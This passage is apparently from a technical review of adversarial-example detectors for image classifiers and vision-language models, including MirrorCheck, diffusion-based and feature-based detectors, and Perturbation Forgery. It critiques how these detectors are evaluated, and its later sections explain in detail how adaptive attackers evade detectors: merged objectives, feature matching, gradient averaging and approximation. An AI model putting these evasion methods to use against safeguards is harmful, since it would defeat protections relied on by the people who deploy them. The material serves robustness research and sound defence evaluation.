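The simplest detector flags an image if this average is unusually large. Zhang and colleagues instead used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the whole vector with the vectors of clean images. This has an advantage over checking only the size. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, a typical sample has a score of size 55.4 and the peak has a score of 0, so a detector that flags only large scores would accept the peak, as a likelihood test does.

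The other approach is to add noise to the image, rebuild it with the diffusion model and measure the reconstruction error. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is about three times as large as a change of 8/255 to each pixel, so it can hide much of the attack while leaving large shapes visible. Much stronger noise would also erase details that the model can't restore, raising the error on clean images.

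*Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) used a diffusion model to transform clean and attacked images, then trained a classifier to tell the results apart. The classifier separated them well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This supports the idea that common attacks move images off the manifold, but the classifier's performance may depend on the attacks in its training data.

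Diffusion is also slow because each denoising step requires a pass through a large network. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) took about five seconds to generate a 512 by 512 image in 50 steps on an A6000 GPU. Detectors that add only a little noise can use fewer steps, but they may have to repeat the process to average out its randomness.

An attacker who knows about the detector can compute gradients through the denoising steps and average them over the noise, though this takes a lot of memory and time. An attacker can also use a diffusion model to make the adversarial examples. Xue and colleagues (2023) did this with Diff-PGD, which uses the model to keep the altered image close to natural images during the attack. Their examples survived diffusion-based cleaning better than ordinary PGD examples did. They would probably also be harder to detect by their distance from the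 manifold, since the attack tries to keep that distance small.

### MirrorCheck: drawing the image again from its caption

All the methods so far start from the image or its features. MirrorCheck starts from the answer. It protects vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, and works in four steps:

1. Ask the model for a caption of the input image.
2. Give the caption to a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, which draws a new image.
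3. Convert both images into lists of numbers with an image encoder such as CLIP.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, $\frac{z_{\text{in}} \cdot z_{\text{gen}}}{\|z_{\text{in}}\|\,\|z_{\text{gen}}\|}$, and flag the input if it is below a threshold.

If an attack makes the model describe a cat as a red bus, the new image will show a bus and have low similarity to the input. This resembles reconstruction from the predicted class, with a caption in place of the class label. Comparing the images with encoders helps because the new image will never match the original pixel by pixel, even when the caption is correct.

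Using just one encoder is risky. For UniDiffuser, one of the protected models, a CLIP encoder called RN50 gave an average similarity of 0.72 for clean images and 0.41 for attacked ones. With another encoder, ViT-B/32, the attacked images scored higher than the clean ones (0.81 against 0.75), and detection accuracy fell to 37%. The attack had probably used that encoder to create the images. Fares and colleagues therefore average the similarities from several encoders. For each check, their "stochastic" version also picks the encoders and the text-to-image model at random and adds slight noise to the encoders' weights.

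They compared MirrorCheck with older detectors, including MagNet, and with several methods designed for vision-language models. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean the image. CIDER measures how denoising changes the match between image and text, and DPS checks whether the model's answer changes when the model is given only parts of the image. The table gives detection accuracy, the share of clean and attacked images that each method classified correctly. The transfer attack uses adversarial images made on a substitute model, while the query attack also uses the target model's responses. The last two rows use an untargeted attack on the model's answers.

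| Protected model and attack | MagNet | DiffPure | CIDER | DPS | MirrorCheck | Stochastic MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, transfer | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| BLIP-2, query | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Img2Prompt, transfer | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| MiniGPT-4, transfer | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA, untargeted | not tested | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
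| OpenFlamingo, untargeted | not tested | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

MirrorCheck did best on the first three rows but not on the others, although the paper reports that it consistently outperforms the baselines. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.65 for clean images and 0.56 for attacked ones, which leaves little room for a threshold between them. Most of the stochastic figures also match the best result from 15 combinations of encoder count and noise level, so a defender who had to choose a combination in advance might do slightly worse.

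Fares and colleagues set each threshold to maximize the detection rate minus the false positive rate. This requires examples of the attack and gives no control over the false positive rate. In a more detailed test with averaged encoders on four models, that rate ranged from about 9% to 22%.

The method can also protect an ordinary classifier by using the predicted class name as the caption. On DenseNet and MobileNet, the stochastic version's accuracy was between 72% and 86%, depending on the attack and settings. A class name gives much less detail than a caption about how the new image should look, which may explain part of the drop.

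### Adaptive tests of MirrorCheck

Captions make gradient attacks harder because they consist of separate words, and a tiny change to an image may leave every word the same. Fares and colleagues worked around this with an "adapter", a small network that converts the captioning model's internal features directly into the text-to-image model's input. They trained it on 34,000 pairs of features from clean ImageNet images. The attack used the real caption to generate the image and the adapter to estimate gradients. They optimized the attacked image to produce the wrong caption while raising its similarity to the regenerated version, averaged over the detector's randomness.

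In the main test, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, detection accuracy was close to 95% with three encoders and low or medium noise, and above 98% with seven or more encoders. However, the test used only ten pairs of images and targets. Even if a detector catches all ten of ten independent attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Repeating the test with three random seeds measures how much the detector's randomness affects the results but doesn't add new images.

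A second test used a different objective and varied how many of the detector's encoders the attacker knew. When the attacker knew every encoder, accuracy was much lower:

| Encoders used by the detector | Fixed weights | Noise added to weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

With one encoder, the detector performed at or near chance if the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Adding encoders improved detection, as did adding noise when the detector had at least two encoders. When the attacker did not know two of the encoders, accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.90. The attack also produced captions less similar to the target than the ordinary transfer attack did, so some images that evaded the detector may not have achieved the attacker's goal.

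The full check took about 15 seconds per image: 0.2 for the caption, 5 for the new image and 10 for the similarity. Fares and colleagues say that reducing generation from 50 steps to 10 lowers the total to 1.2 seconds with little loss of accuracy. Cutting steps alone would save only about four seconds, so the faster version must also compute the similarity much faster, perhaps by using fewer encoders. That could make the detector less secure, because it was weakest against an informed attacker when it used only one or two encoders.

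## Comparing the three families on fixed attacks

Most of the detection rates so far come from a detector's own designers, who also chose the classifier, the attacks and the threshold. Such results can't rank the detectors. A fair comparison on fixed attacks takes six steps:

1. Run every detector on the same classifier and the same images. Split the clean images into one set for fitting the detectors, one for setting thresholds and one for testing.
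2. Attack images that the classifier labels correctly, and keep only the altered versions that it mislabels. (Detectors with a classifier of their own, such as capsule networks, can't share these examples, so the undetected rate is a fairer measure for them.)
3. Set every threshold for the same false positive rate, then measure the actual rate on the test images.
4. Include attacks that played no part in training any of the detectors.
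5. Run the detectors on clean images with random noise as large as the attack's changes. One way is to keep the size of the attack's change at every pixel but choose its sign at random.
6. Time every detector on the same hardware, including any extra networks and altered copies that it needs.

For step 3, *A Few Large Shifts* sorts the scores of $n$ clean images from low to high and uses the one at position

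$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold for a false positive rate of $\alpha$. With 1,000 images and a target of 1%, this is the 991st score. In its own test, a threshold set on 5,000 images for a 5% rate flagged 5.58% of another 5,000. Severe but harmless changes in the data pushed the rate up, and setting the threshold again on clean images of the new kind brought it back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

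Step 4 is easy to get wrong. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains one detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each of them, but notes that this doesn't test unseen attacks. It tests those separately, by training on white-box attacks and testing on black-box ones, and vice versa. Detectors can do much worse on attacks they weren't trained on. In *A Few Large Shifts*, LID's AUROC for PGD on ImageNet was 0.981 when its training included PGD and 0.526 when it did not.

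The noisy images in step 5 show whether a detector responds to attacks or to any alteration. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested a Mahalanobis score on images altered to fool deepfake detectors. Real photographs with ordinary JPEG compression scored as more abnormal than the attacked images, with an AUROC near zero. A test that used only untouched photographs as the clean class would not have revealed this.

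### Eight detectors on four datasets

In the broadest comparison, from 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues ran eight detectors on small convolutional classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and on a larger network for Tiny ImageNet that was only 65% accurate. The attacker never knew about the detector. The white-box tests used 17 to 19 combinations of attack and budget per dataset, including FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and PGD in three norms. The four black-box attacks were Square Attack, HopSkipJump (which needs only the predicted labels), small rotations and shifts, and an attack that changes a few pixels. They also transferred attacks from a substitute network. They counted only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier.

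Four of the detectors are new to this report. NSS learns how PGD alters the pixel statistics of natural images. DNR fits additional classifiers to the hidden layers and rejects an input if their combined confidence is low. SFAD, Aldahdooh and colleagues' own method, combines confidence, uncertainty and disagreement between classifiers. NIC learns what clean activations look like at each layer and how predictions normally change from one layer to the next.

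The table gives average detection rates in percent, with the average false positive rate in brackets for the white-box tests.

| Detector | Evidence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, black-box | CIFAR-10, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | Reconstruction error | 78.7 (0.2) | 10.1 (0.8) | 40.4 (0.5) | 1.2 (0.9) | 24.5 | 13.8 |
| Feature squeezing | Predictions | 94.6 (5.3) | 43.9 (5.1) | 35.1 (5.1) | 28.6 (5.3) | 47.9 | 44.5 |
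| DNR | Features and confidence | 67.2 (10.0) | 27.2 (10.0) | 34.5 (10.0) | not tested | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| SFAD | Features and confidence | 90.0 (10.8) | 51.7 (10.9) | 49.8 (11.0) | 35.5 (16.4) | 93.0 | 65.5 |
| Kernel density and dropout | Features and uncertainty | 53.0 (2.3) | 46.3 (3.9) | 48.7 (8.6) | 30.6 (1.9) | 33.5 | 26.0 |
| LID | Features | 76.1 (1.2) | 67.1 (10.0) | 58.5 (10.8) | 45.9 (8.1) | 88.8 | 30.4 |
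| NIC | Features | 99.8 (10.1) | 78.7 (10.1) | 85.7 (10.0) | 100.0 (10.1) | 58.2 | not tested |
| NSS | Pixel statistics | 77.2 (0.0) | 47.9 (6.6) | 54.2 (0.5) | 44.8 (21.9) | 22.8 | 46.8 |

On white-box attacks, MagNet came fourth on MNIST, sixth on SVHN and last on the other two datasets. It beat feature squeezing only on SVHN. NIC had the highest detection rate on every dataset.

This ranking is unreliable because the detectors' false positive rates differ so much. MagNet flagged fewer than 1% of clean images on every dataset, although Aldahdooh and colleagues aimed for 5% on all but MNIST. NIC flagged about 10%. If a service received a million images like those in SVHN, 100 of them adversarial, MagNet would catch 40 attacks and raise about 4,900 false alarms, while NIC would catch 86 and raise about 100,000. A defender could reduce NIC's false alarms to MagNet's level by ignoring 95%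 of its alarms at random, but detection would then fall to about 4%. A stricter threshold would probably do better, but the published figures don't show by how much.

A looser threshold might not help MagNet much on CIFAR-10, where it flagged 0.6% of PGD examples at a budget of 8/255 and 0.8% of clean images. Osada and colleagues' tests of an ordinary autoencoder also suggest this, with an AUROC of 0.62 on similar attacks. The comparison understates what the complete MagNet system can do, because it tested only the reconstruction error and left out the checks on predictions and the reformer that repairs images.

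The kernel density and LID detectors had an advantage because Aldahdooh and colleagues trained them on the same attack used to test them. LID caught 94.4% of PGD examples made on the protected CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255, but only 2.8% of those transferred from a substitute that differed by one dropout layer. For kernel density, the rates were 92.3% and 1.9%. Both detectors had apparently learned how PGD behaves on one network. Detection rates for MagNet and feature squeezing, which were not trained on any attacks, changed much less on average.

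NIC caught every adversarial example in all 21 white-box and black-box tests on Tiny ImageNet, including attacks with very small changes, but missed a fifth of the white-box attacks on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, it may have detected something other than the attack, such as a difference in how the experimenters stored or processed the altered images. Testing NIC on randomly noised images that had gone through the same processing would have settled this. NIC also needed the most computation to train and run and the most storage, which is why the table has no result for it on transferred attacks.

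### Why the ranking changes

The averages hide reversals between individual attacks. These detection rates come from the same comparison:

| Dataset and attack | MagNet | Feature squeezing | Kernel density and dropout | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD, ℓ2 budget 1 | 11.0% | 98.1% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| MNIST, PGD, ℓ2 budget 2 | 93.3% | 85.6% | 0.7% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | 0.6% | 73.6% | 37.0% | 30.5% |
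| CIFAR-10, PGD, ℓ∞ budget 16/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| SVHN, PGD, ℓ∞ budget 16/255 | 93.0% | 0.5% | 95.8% | 89.8% |
| SVHN, Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 8.3% | 67.0% | 55.1% | 43.4% |

A rough calculation shows why MagNet depends so heavily on the dataset and the size of the change. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs clean photographs with a typical ℓ2 error of 4, and the detection threshold is 6. If the autoencoder removes an attack's whole change, and that change is unrelated to the ordinary error, the total error is $\sqrt{4^2 + a^2}$, where $a$ is the ℓ2 size of the change. On a 32 by 32 colour image, FGSM budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 give sizes of about 1.7, 3.5 and 7.0. The total errors are then about 4.4, 5.3 and 8.0, so only the largest attack crosses the threshold. MagNet's measured detection rates for these budgets on CIFAR-10 were 0.7%, 3.1% and 100%.

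The house numbers in SVHN have less fine texture than the photographs in CIFAR-10, so an autoencoder should rebuild them more accurately. With a clean error of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, even the smallest of these attacks produces an error of 2.0 and triggers an alarm. This may be why MagNet caught 65.7% of PGD examples on SVHN at 8/255 but almost none on CIFAR-10.

Feature squeezing, by contrast, is worse at detecting larger changes, because they survive the smoothing. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 0.2% of the attacked images but 5.1% of clean ones, so the classifier's answers were more stable on those attacked images than on clean ones. Kernel density and LID work better when a long attack pushes the features far from their usual region, provided the detector has learned which way they move.

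The attack's norm matters most for detectors that learn the pattern of a change. On SVHN, NSS caught 95.5% of PGD examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but only 2.3% of those with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Part of the gap arises because the ℓ∞ budget allows a larger change, with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. The rest is probably because an ℓ2 attack can concentrate its change in parts of the image.

Recent papers report similar reversals. The detector in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) matched or beat its baselines on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and the basic iterative method, but did worse than Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) under Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. In *FeatureLens* (2025), two baselines did reasonably well against gradient attacks but much worse on DAmageNet, a published collection of adversarial images that transfer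 between classifiers.

### Equal AUROC, different detectors

Using AUROC avoids the problem of unequal thresholds, but it doesn't show which detector is better at a given false positive rate. Suppose two detectors each score the same 100 clean images and ten adversarial ones. These invented figures give the number of clean images that each adversarial image outscored:

- Detector A: 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 50, 50
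- Detector B: 82, 84, 86, 88, 89, 90, 92, 94, 97, 98

Both lists add up to 900 out of a possible 1,000, so both detectors have an AUROC of 0.90. At a 1% false positive rate, an adversarial image triggers an alarm only if it outscores at least 99 of the clean images.

| False positive rate | Attacks caught by A | Attacks caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
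| 20% | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Detector A might be a reconstruction detector facing eight large attacks and two small ones. Detector B scores all ten as slightly unusual but none as extreme. A defender who sends one image in five to a second check should choose B, while one who can tolerate only a few false alarms should choose A. A comparison should therefore report AUROC together with the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and at 0.1% if there are enough clean images.

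### Perturbation Forgery

A detector that has to handle unseen attacks could train on artificial noise that resembles many attacks at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, built one this way (they are not the group behind the class-conditional GAN):

1. Run FGSM on 1,000 clean images and record the changes it makes. Fit a Gaussian distribution to them, with mean $\hat{\mu}$ and covariance $\hat{\Sigma}$.
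2. For each training batch $i$, shift the distribution at random: $\hat{\mu}_i = \hat{\mu} + \alpha_i m_i$ and $\hat{\Sigma}_i = \hat{\Sigma} + \beta_i V_i$, where $m_i$ and $V_i$ are random and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ limit the size of the shift.
3. Draw noise from the shifted distribution and keep it only along edges within the most prominent parts of the image.
4. Add the noise to half of the images in the batch, and train a network to tell them from the untouched half.

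The theory behind this is that the noise from all attacks in a given norm lies close together, so enough random shifts should cover it. However, the theorem assumes that the attacks' noise distributions have similar means and spreads, which is most of what it is meant to prove, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

Wang and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes. For each gradient attack, they used 1,000 adversarial images and a budget of 4/255. None of the detectors had trained on the test attacks. Among the attacks, MIM adds momentum to the basic iterative method, TTP makes adversarial images with a GAN, and Diff-PGD makes them with a diffusion model. Among the detectors, LiBRe measures uncertainty with a Bayesian network, and SPAD trains on artificially altered real images. EPS-AD, Zhang and colleagues' diffusion detector, uses the expected perturbation score. DIRE, originally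 a detector of AI-generated images, uses a diffusion model's reconstruction error.

| Detector | Needs the protected model | AUROC, MIM | AUROC, TTP | AUROC, Diff-PGD | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | yes | 0.915 | not tested | not tested | 1.8 |
| LiBRe | yes | 0.873 | not tested | not tested | 2.6 |
| SPAD | no | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.888 | 4.6 |
| EPS-AD | no | 0.992 | 0.700 | 0.151 | 396.8 |
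| DIRE | no | not tested | 0.910 | 0.914 | not tested |
| Perturbation Forgery | no | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.922 | 4.9 |

Wang and colleagues' summary table uses MIM to represent unseen attacks, which makes their method, Perturbation Forgery, look slightly better than it does in the full results. There, EPS-AD had the higher AUROC on six of the eight gradient-based attacks, although the gaps were below 0.01. The two methods differ much more in speed. EPS-AD takes nearly four seconds per image, so it would need about 46 processors to check a million images a day, while Perturbation Forgery would need one.

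EPS-AD's AUROC of 0.151 on Diff-PGD means that it usually scored attacked images as more natural than clean ones, which is consistent with that attack's design. DIRE may have succeeded for the same reason that EPS-AD failed, since a detector of generated images can learn to flag images that fit a generative model unusually well. A generative model therefore still provided useful evidence against these attacks, but a detector that looked only for a poor fit tended to score clean images as more likely to be attacked.

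When the artificial noise was not restricted to edges, Perturbation Forgery's AUROC on Diff-PGD fell from 0.922 to 0.555, because attacks made with generative models concentrate their changes in small areas. ODIN, the only confidence-based baseline, scored 0.633 and 0.697 in two tests on altered faces, compared with 0.976 and 0.922 for Perturbation Forgery.

These results leave out the noise control, which matters more for Perturbation Forgery than for any other detector. Perturbation Forgery is trained to treat clean images with added random noise as adversarial, so it may also flag a harmless photograph from a noisy camera. Wang and colleagues describe AutoAttack and two other attacks as "adaptive", but in this test the attacker didn't know about the detector. Zhou and colleagues later compared Perturbation Forgery, which they call PFD, with USAD under an adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack.

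### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

No recent study seems to compare all three families on a wide range of attacks at one false positive rate. The closest is a small test in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025), which covers EPS-AD, LID, Mahalanobis distance, LiBRe and a new detector that uses the entropy of the classifier's predictions. All five were tested on seven attacks against a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. LID, Mahalanobis distance and EPS-AD were trained only on FGSM, and the entropy detector only on clean images.

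EPS-AD detected at least 99% of examples from five of the attacks but only 76% to 78% from Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Each detector's lowest detection rate on any attack was 82.6% for the entropy detector, 82.2% for Mahalanobis distance, 76.3% for LID, 75.9% for EPS-AD and below 60% for LiBRe. The entropy detector's 0.4-point lead over Mahalanobis distance is too small to mean much, especially as the comparison lists no false positive rates. The paper also reports that the entropies of clean and attacked images overlap on CIFAR-100 under Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, so the entropy detector's result may not hold on harder datasets.

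Other recent comparisons leave out at least one family. Zhou and colleagues compared their batch test mainly with other batch tests. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran a controlled comparison using detector-aware attacks, with only feature detectors as baselines. *A Few Large Shifts* covers features and predictions but no diffusion model.

*A Few Large Shifts* includes a reconstruction method that works much better than MagNet did on CIFAR-10. It uses small networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. Its AUROC was 0.969 on PGD at a budget of about 5/255 and 0.9999 on AutoAttack, but only 0.854 on Square Attack. A second score, which measures how much mild changes to the image alter the prediction, reached 0.975 on Square Attack. Combining the two scores requires additional networks about 1.5 times the size of the classifier.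 BEYOND, the strongest earlier method in the paper's comparison, scored about 0.99 on every attack but needs an external image encoder about 12 times the classifier's size.

LID's results varied between the older papers, and they vary even more between these recent ones. On PGD examples that LID had not seen in training, its AUROC was 0.975 in Wang and colleagues' test and 0.526 in *A Few Large Shifts*. That gap of 0.45 is larger than any difference between the detectors in Wang and colleagues' tests on gradient attacks. Both tests of LID used ImageNet photographs and similar budgets, but they differed in the number of classes and probably in the classifier and the attack used for training.

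## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

A detector can do well in an adaptive test because it is hard to evade or because the experimenters wrote a poor attack, and the results alone don't show which. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had passed adaptive tests run by their own designers, and broke every one using techniques that were already well known. Judging a detector therefore means judging the attack used to test it, which requires some understanding of how a good attack works.

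### One objective for the classifier and the detector

Adding the detector's weighted score to the attack's objective often fails. The search may keep improving one term after its goal is met, or a term may vary so much in size that no single weight suits the whole search. One remedy, used against MagNet, is a penalty that drops to zero once the detector accepts the image.

In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner merged the two models into a single classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". If $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ are the classifier's logits and $D$ is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image, then

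$$G_i(x) = Z_i(x) \ \text{ for } i \le N, \qquad G_{N+1}(x) = \big(D(x) + 1\big)\max_j Z_j(x).$$

Suppose an attacked image of a cat has logits of 2 for cat, 8 for dog and 1 for truck. If $D = 0.5$, the extra class has a logit of (1 + 0.5) × 8 = 12, which is the largest. If the attacker lowers $D$ to −0.25, the extra class has a logit of (1 − 0.25) × 8 = 6, and the answer is "dog". An ordinary targeted attack on $G$ therefore fools both models at once, as long as the largest logit is positive.

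Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The original attack on GAT was not consistent, because it could raise the score of a detector for the wrong class. Running such an attack for longer doesn't help, since even the best possible value of its objective may not give a successful attack.

### Copying the features of a clean image

An attacker can fool both the classifier and the detector by altering an image to match the logits or hidden features of a clean image from another class. Attacks of this kind broke *The Odds are Odd* and the CIFAR-10 version of deep Bayes. If the classifier and the detector both depend only on the matched values, a close match usually gives the altered image the same label as the clean one and nearly the same detector score. The attacker doesn't need the detector's gradients or a tuned weight to balance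 fooling the classifier against evading the detector.

An attack on the features alone works less well against a detector that also uses the pixels. The altered image still looks like the original whatever its features are, so an attacker facing a reconstruction detector has to include the reconstruction error in the objective.

### Randomness and long reconstructions

If a detector adds random noise or switches off random units, the gradient from a single run may point in a direction that helps only for that run. The attacker can average over $n$ runs:

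$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x),$$

where $r_i$ is the randomness in run $i$. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, a review of work on robustness testing, recommends at least 50 draws when testing a random defence.

Some detectors contain steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) proposed running the real step in the forward pass but using a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. If a step $g$ only cleans the image, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the approximation can be $x$ itself.

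That shortcut is useless against the reconstruction error itself. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$, then

$$\nabla_x \|x - g(x)\|_2^2 = 2\,(I - J)^\top \big(x - g(x)\big).$$

Replacing $g(x)$ with $x$ in the gradient makes $J = I$, so the gradient is zero everywhere. An experimenter could then mistake a broken attack for a secure detector. Treating the reconstruction as fixed during each step ($J = 0$) at least pulls the image towards its reconstruction, but the true gradient is better.

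Computing the true gradient through a diffusion model normally requires storing intermediate results from every denoising step. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. The method's memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues found that diffusion-based cleaning lost its apparent robustness once they computed gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

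### Signs that an attack failed to optimise

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defense obfuscates gradients. For a detector, an attack should count as successful only if the same image fools the classifier and passes the detector.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps. GraphRectify's results show this pattern.
- An attack that uses only the model's outputs succeeds more often than one that uses gradients.
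- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the whole image with a clean one from another class that the detector accepts, so the success rate should reach 100%.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference and found that seven obstructed gradients in some way. They broke six of these completely and one partly. LID was among the seven, and they report 5% accuracy for it on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. They caution that the five signs may not reveal every failed attack, so it helps to inspect the optimisation directly.

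Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. It is not a detector, but its original tests overstated its robustness in a way that a detector's tests could too. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 for a version with adversarial training, using attacks of 20 to 40 steps. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss jumped up and down instead of improving steadily. A plot of the loss around an image showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so each gradient was valid only in a tiny region. They then averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

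A good evaluation should therefore include a plot of the loss against the number of steps and a check that the images with the best loss are the ones that succeed.

### The ten-detector study

Carlini and Wagner took the ten detectors from seven papers and tested each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both. They used targeted attacks and measured the average ℓ2 change the attacker needed. Three of the detectors use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes images by the directions in which they vary, ordered from most variation to least.

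In the table, "FPR" is the false positive rate. The last column gives the average change needed to fool the undefended classifier, then the change needed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | MNIST: 98.5% detected. CIFAR-10: 70% at 40% FPR | MNIST: 2.05 to 2.26 |
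| Separate network that reads pixels | MNIST: 98% detected. CIFAR-10: 70% at 40% FPR | MNIST: 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Separate network that reads hidden layers | CIFAR-10: 81% at 28% FPR | CIFAR-10: 0.169 to 0.227 |
| PCA of pixels | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Broken on MNIST |
| PCA before classification | Not tested | MNIST: easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of hidden layers (first stage) | MNIST: 62% at 37% FPR. CIFAR-10: 56% at 40% FPR | Not needed |
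| Batch test with MMD | Failed on both | Not needed |
| Kernel density | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST: 75% detected. CIFAR-10: 95% | MNIST: 2.05 to 3.68. CIFAR-10: about five times larger, at 1.1 |
| Blurring the image | MNIST: corrected 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase |

Several detectors failed even when the attacker did not try to evade them, because their designers had tested them only on weak attacks. The network that reads hidden layers caught 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple attack, but did much worse against the Carlini–Wagner attack, as the table shows. The MMD test failed even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, although Gao and colleagues later made this kind of test work by changing the kernel.

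Running PCA on pixels detected attacks on MNIST because of the images' blank borders, which are specific to that dataset. The pixels around the edge of an MNIST image are almost always exactly zero, and the last principal components mostly describe those pixels. Ordinary attacks change these pixels slightly, and the detector picks up the change. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the later components unchanged. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, so the detector can't rely on this signal there.

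Dropout uncertainty was the hardest detector to evade overall. Carlini and Wagner say it required the largest change to the image of any detector. That was clearly true on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST their own figure for kernel density is slightly higher. Even on CIFAR-10, the required change of 1.1 is invisible, and it is smaller than changing every value by 8/255.

Their first attack on dropout also shows how easily an adaptive test can make a detector look stronger than it is. They used the merged classifier $G$, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The uncertainty score came from softmax probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no weight in the objective worked well. They then sampled several fixed versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for an image that fooled all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the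 time.

Hiding the detector's parameters didn't help much either. Against the classifier with an extra class, 98% of the limited-knowledge attacks succeeded, with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an undefended classifier. Against the kernel density detector on MNIST, an attacker with only 5% of the training data needed no larger a change than one who knew everything. Attacks on the dropout detector transferred 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes were about 15% larger.

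### Combining weak detectors

If each detector misses different attacks, running several together might catch them all. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this on CIFAR-10 with three of the ten detectors: the network that takes pixels as input, the one that takes hidden-layer activations, and kernel density. The combined detector flagged an image if any of the three did. The attack used the same merged classifier as before, with $D(x)$ set to the largest of the three outputs. The average ℓ2 change rose from 0.11 without a detector to 0.18 with all three, which is still imperceptible.

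One reason is that an image made to evade one detector often evades another:

| Attack designed to evade | Also evades the pixel network | Also evades the hidden-layer network | Also evades kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Hidden-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The last column is not strong evidence of transfer, because kernel density was already ineffective on CIFAR-10. The other two detectors were also weak on that dataset, so the experiment shows that combining three poor detectors doesn't produce a good one. It doesn't test whether combining strong detectors that use different evidence would work better. USAD's two statistics were much harder to evade together than separately, although the attack in that test was weak.

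Warren He and colleagues also attacked an early version of feature squeezing that combined colour-depth reduction with median smoothing. They succeeded on every MNIST image and needed an average change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 against colour-depth reduction alone. The adversarial images had an average score of 0.209, which was below the detection threshold of 0.3076 but well above the 0.0029 used in Xu and colleagues' later MNIST detector. The later threshold would probably have caught most of them.

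On CIFAR-10, the combined defence appeared easier to beat than colour-depth reduction alone: successful attacks changed the image by an average of 0.60 against the combination and 0.95 against colour-depth reduction. An image that evades the combination should nearly always evade colour-depth reduction too, so the 0.95 probably reflects a poor search. Rounding the colours removes the gradient, and He and colleagues relied on the optimiser finding, by chance, images that still worked after rounding.

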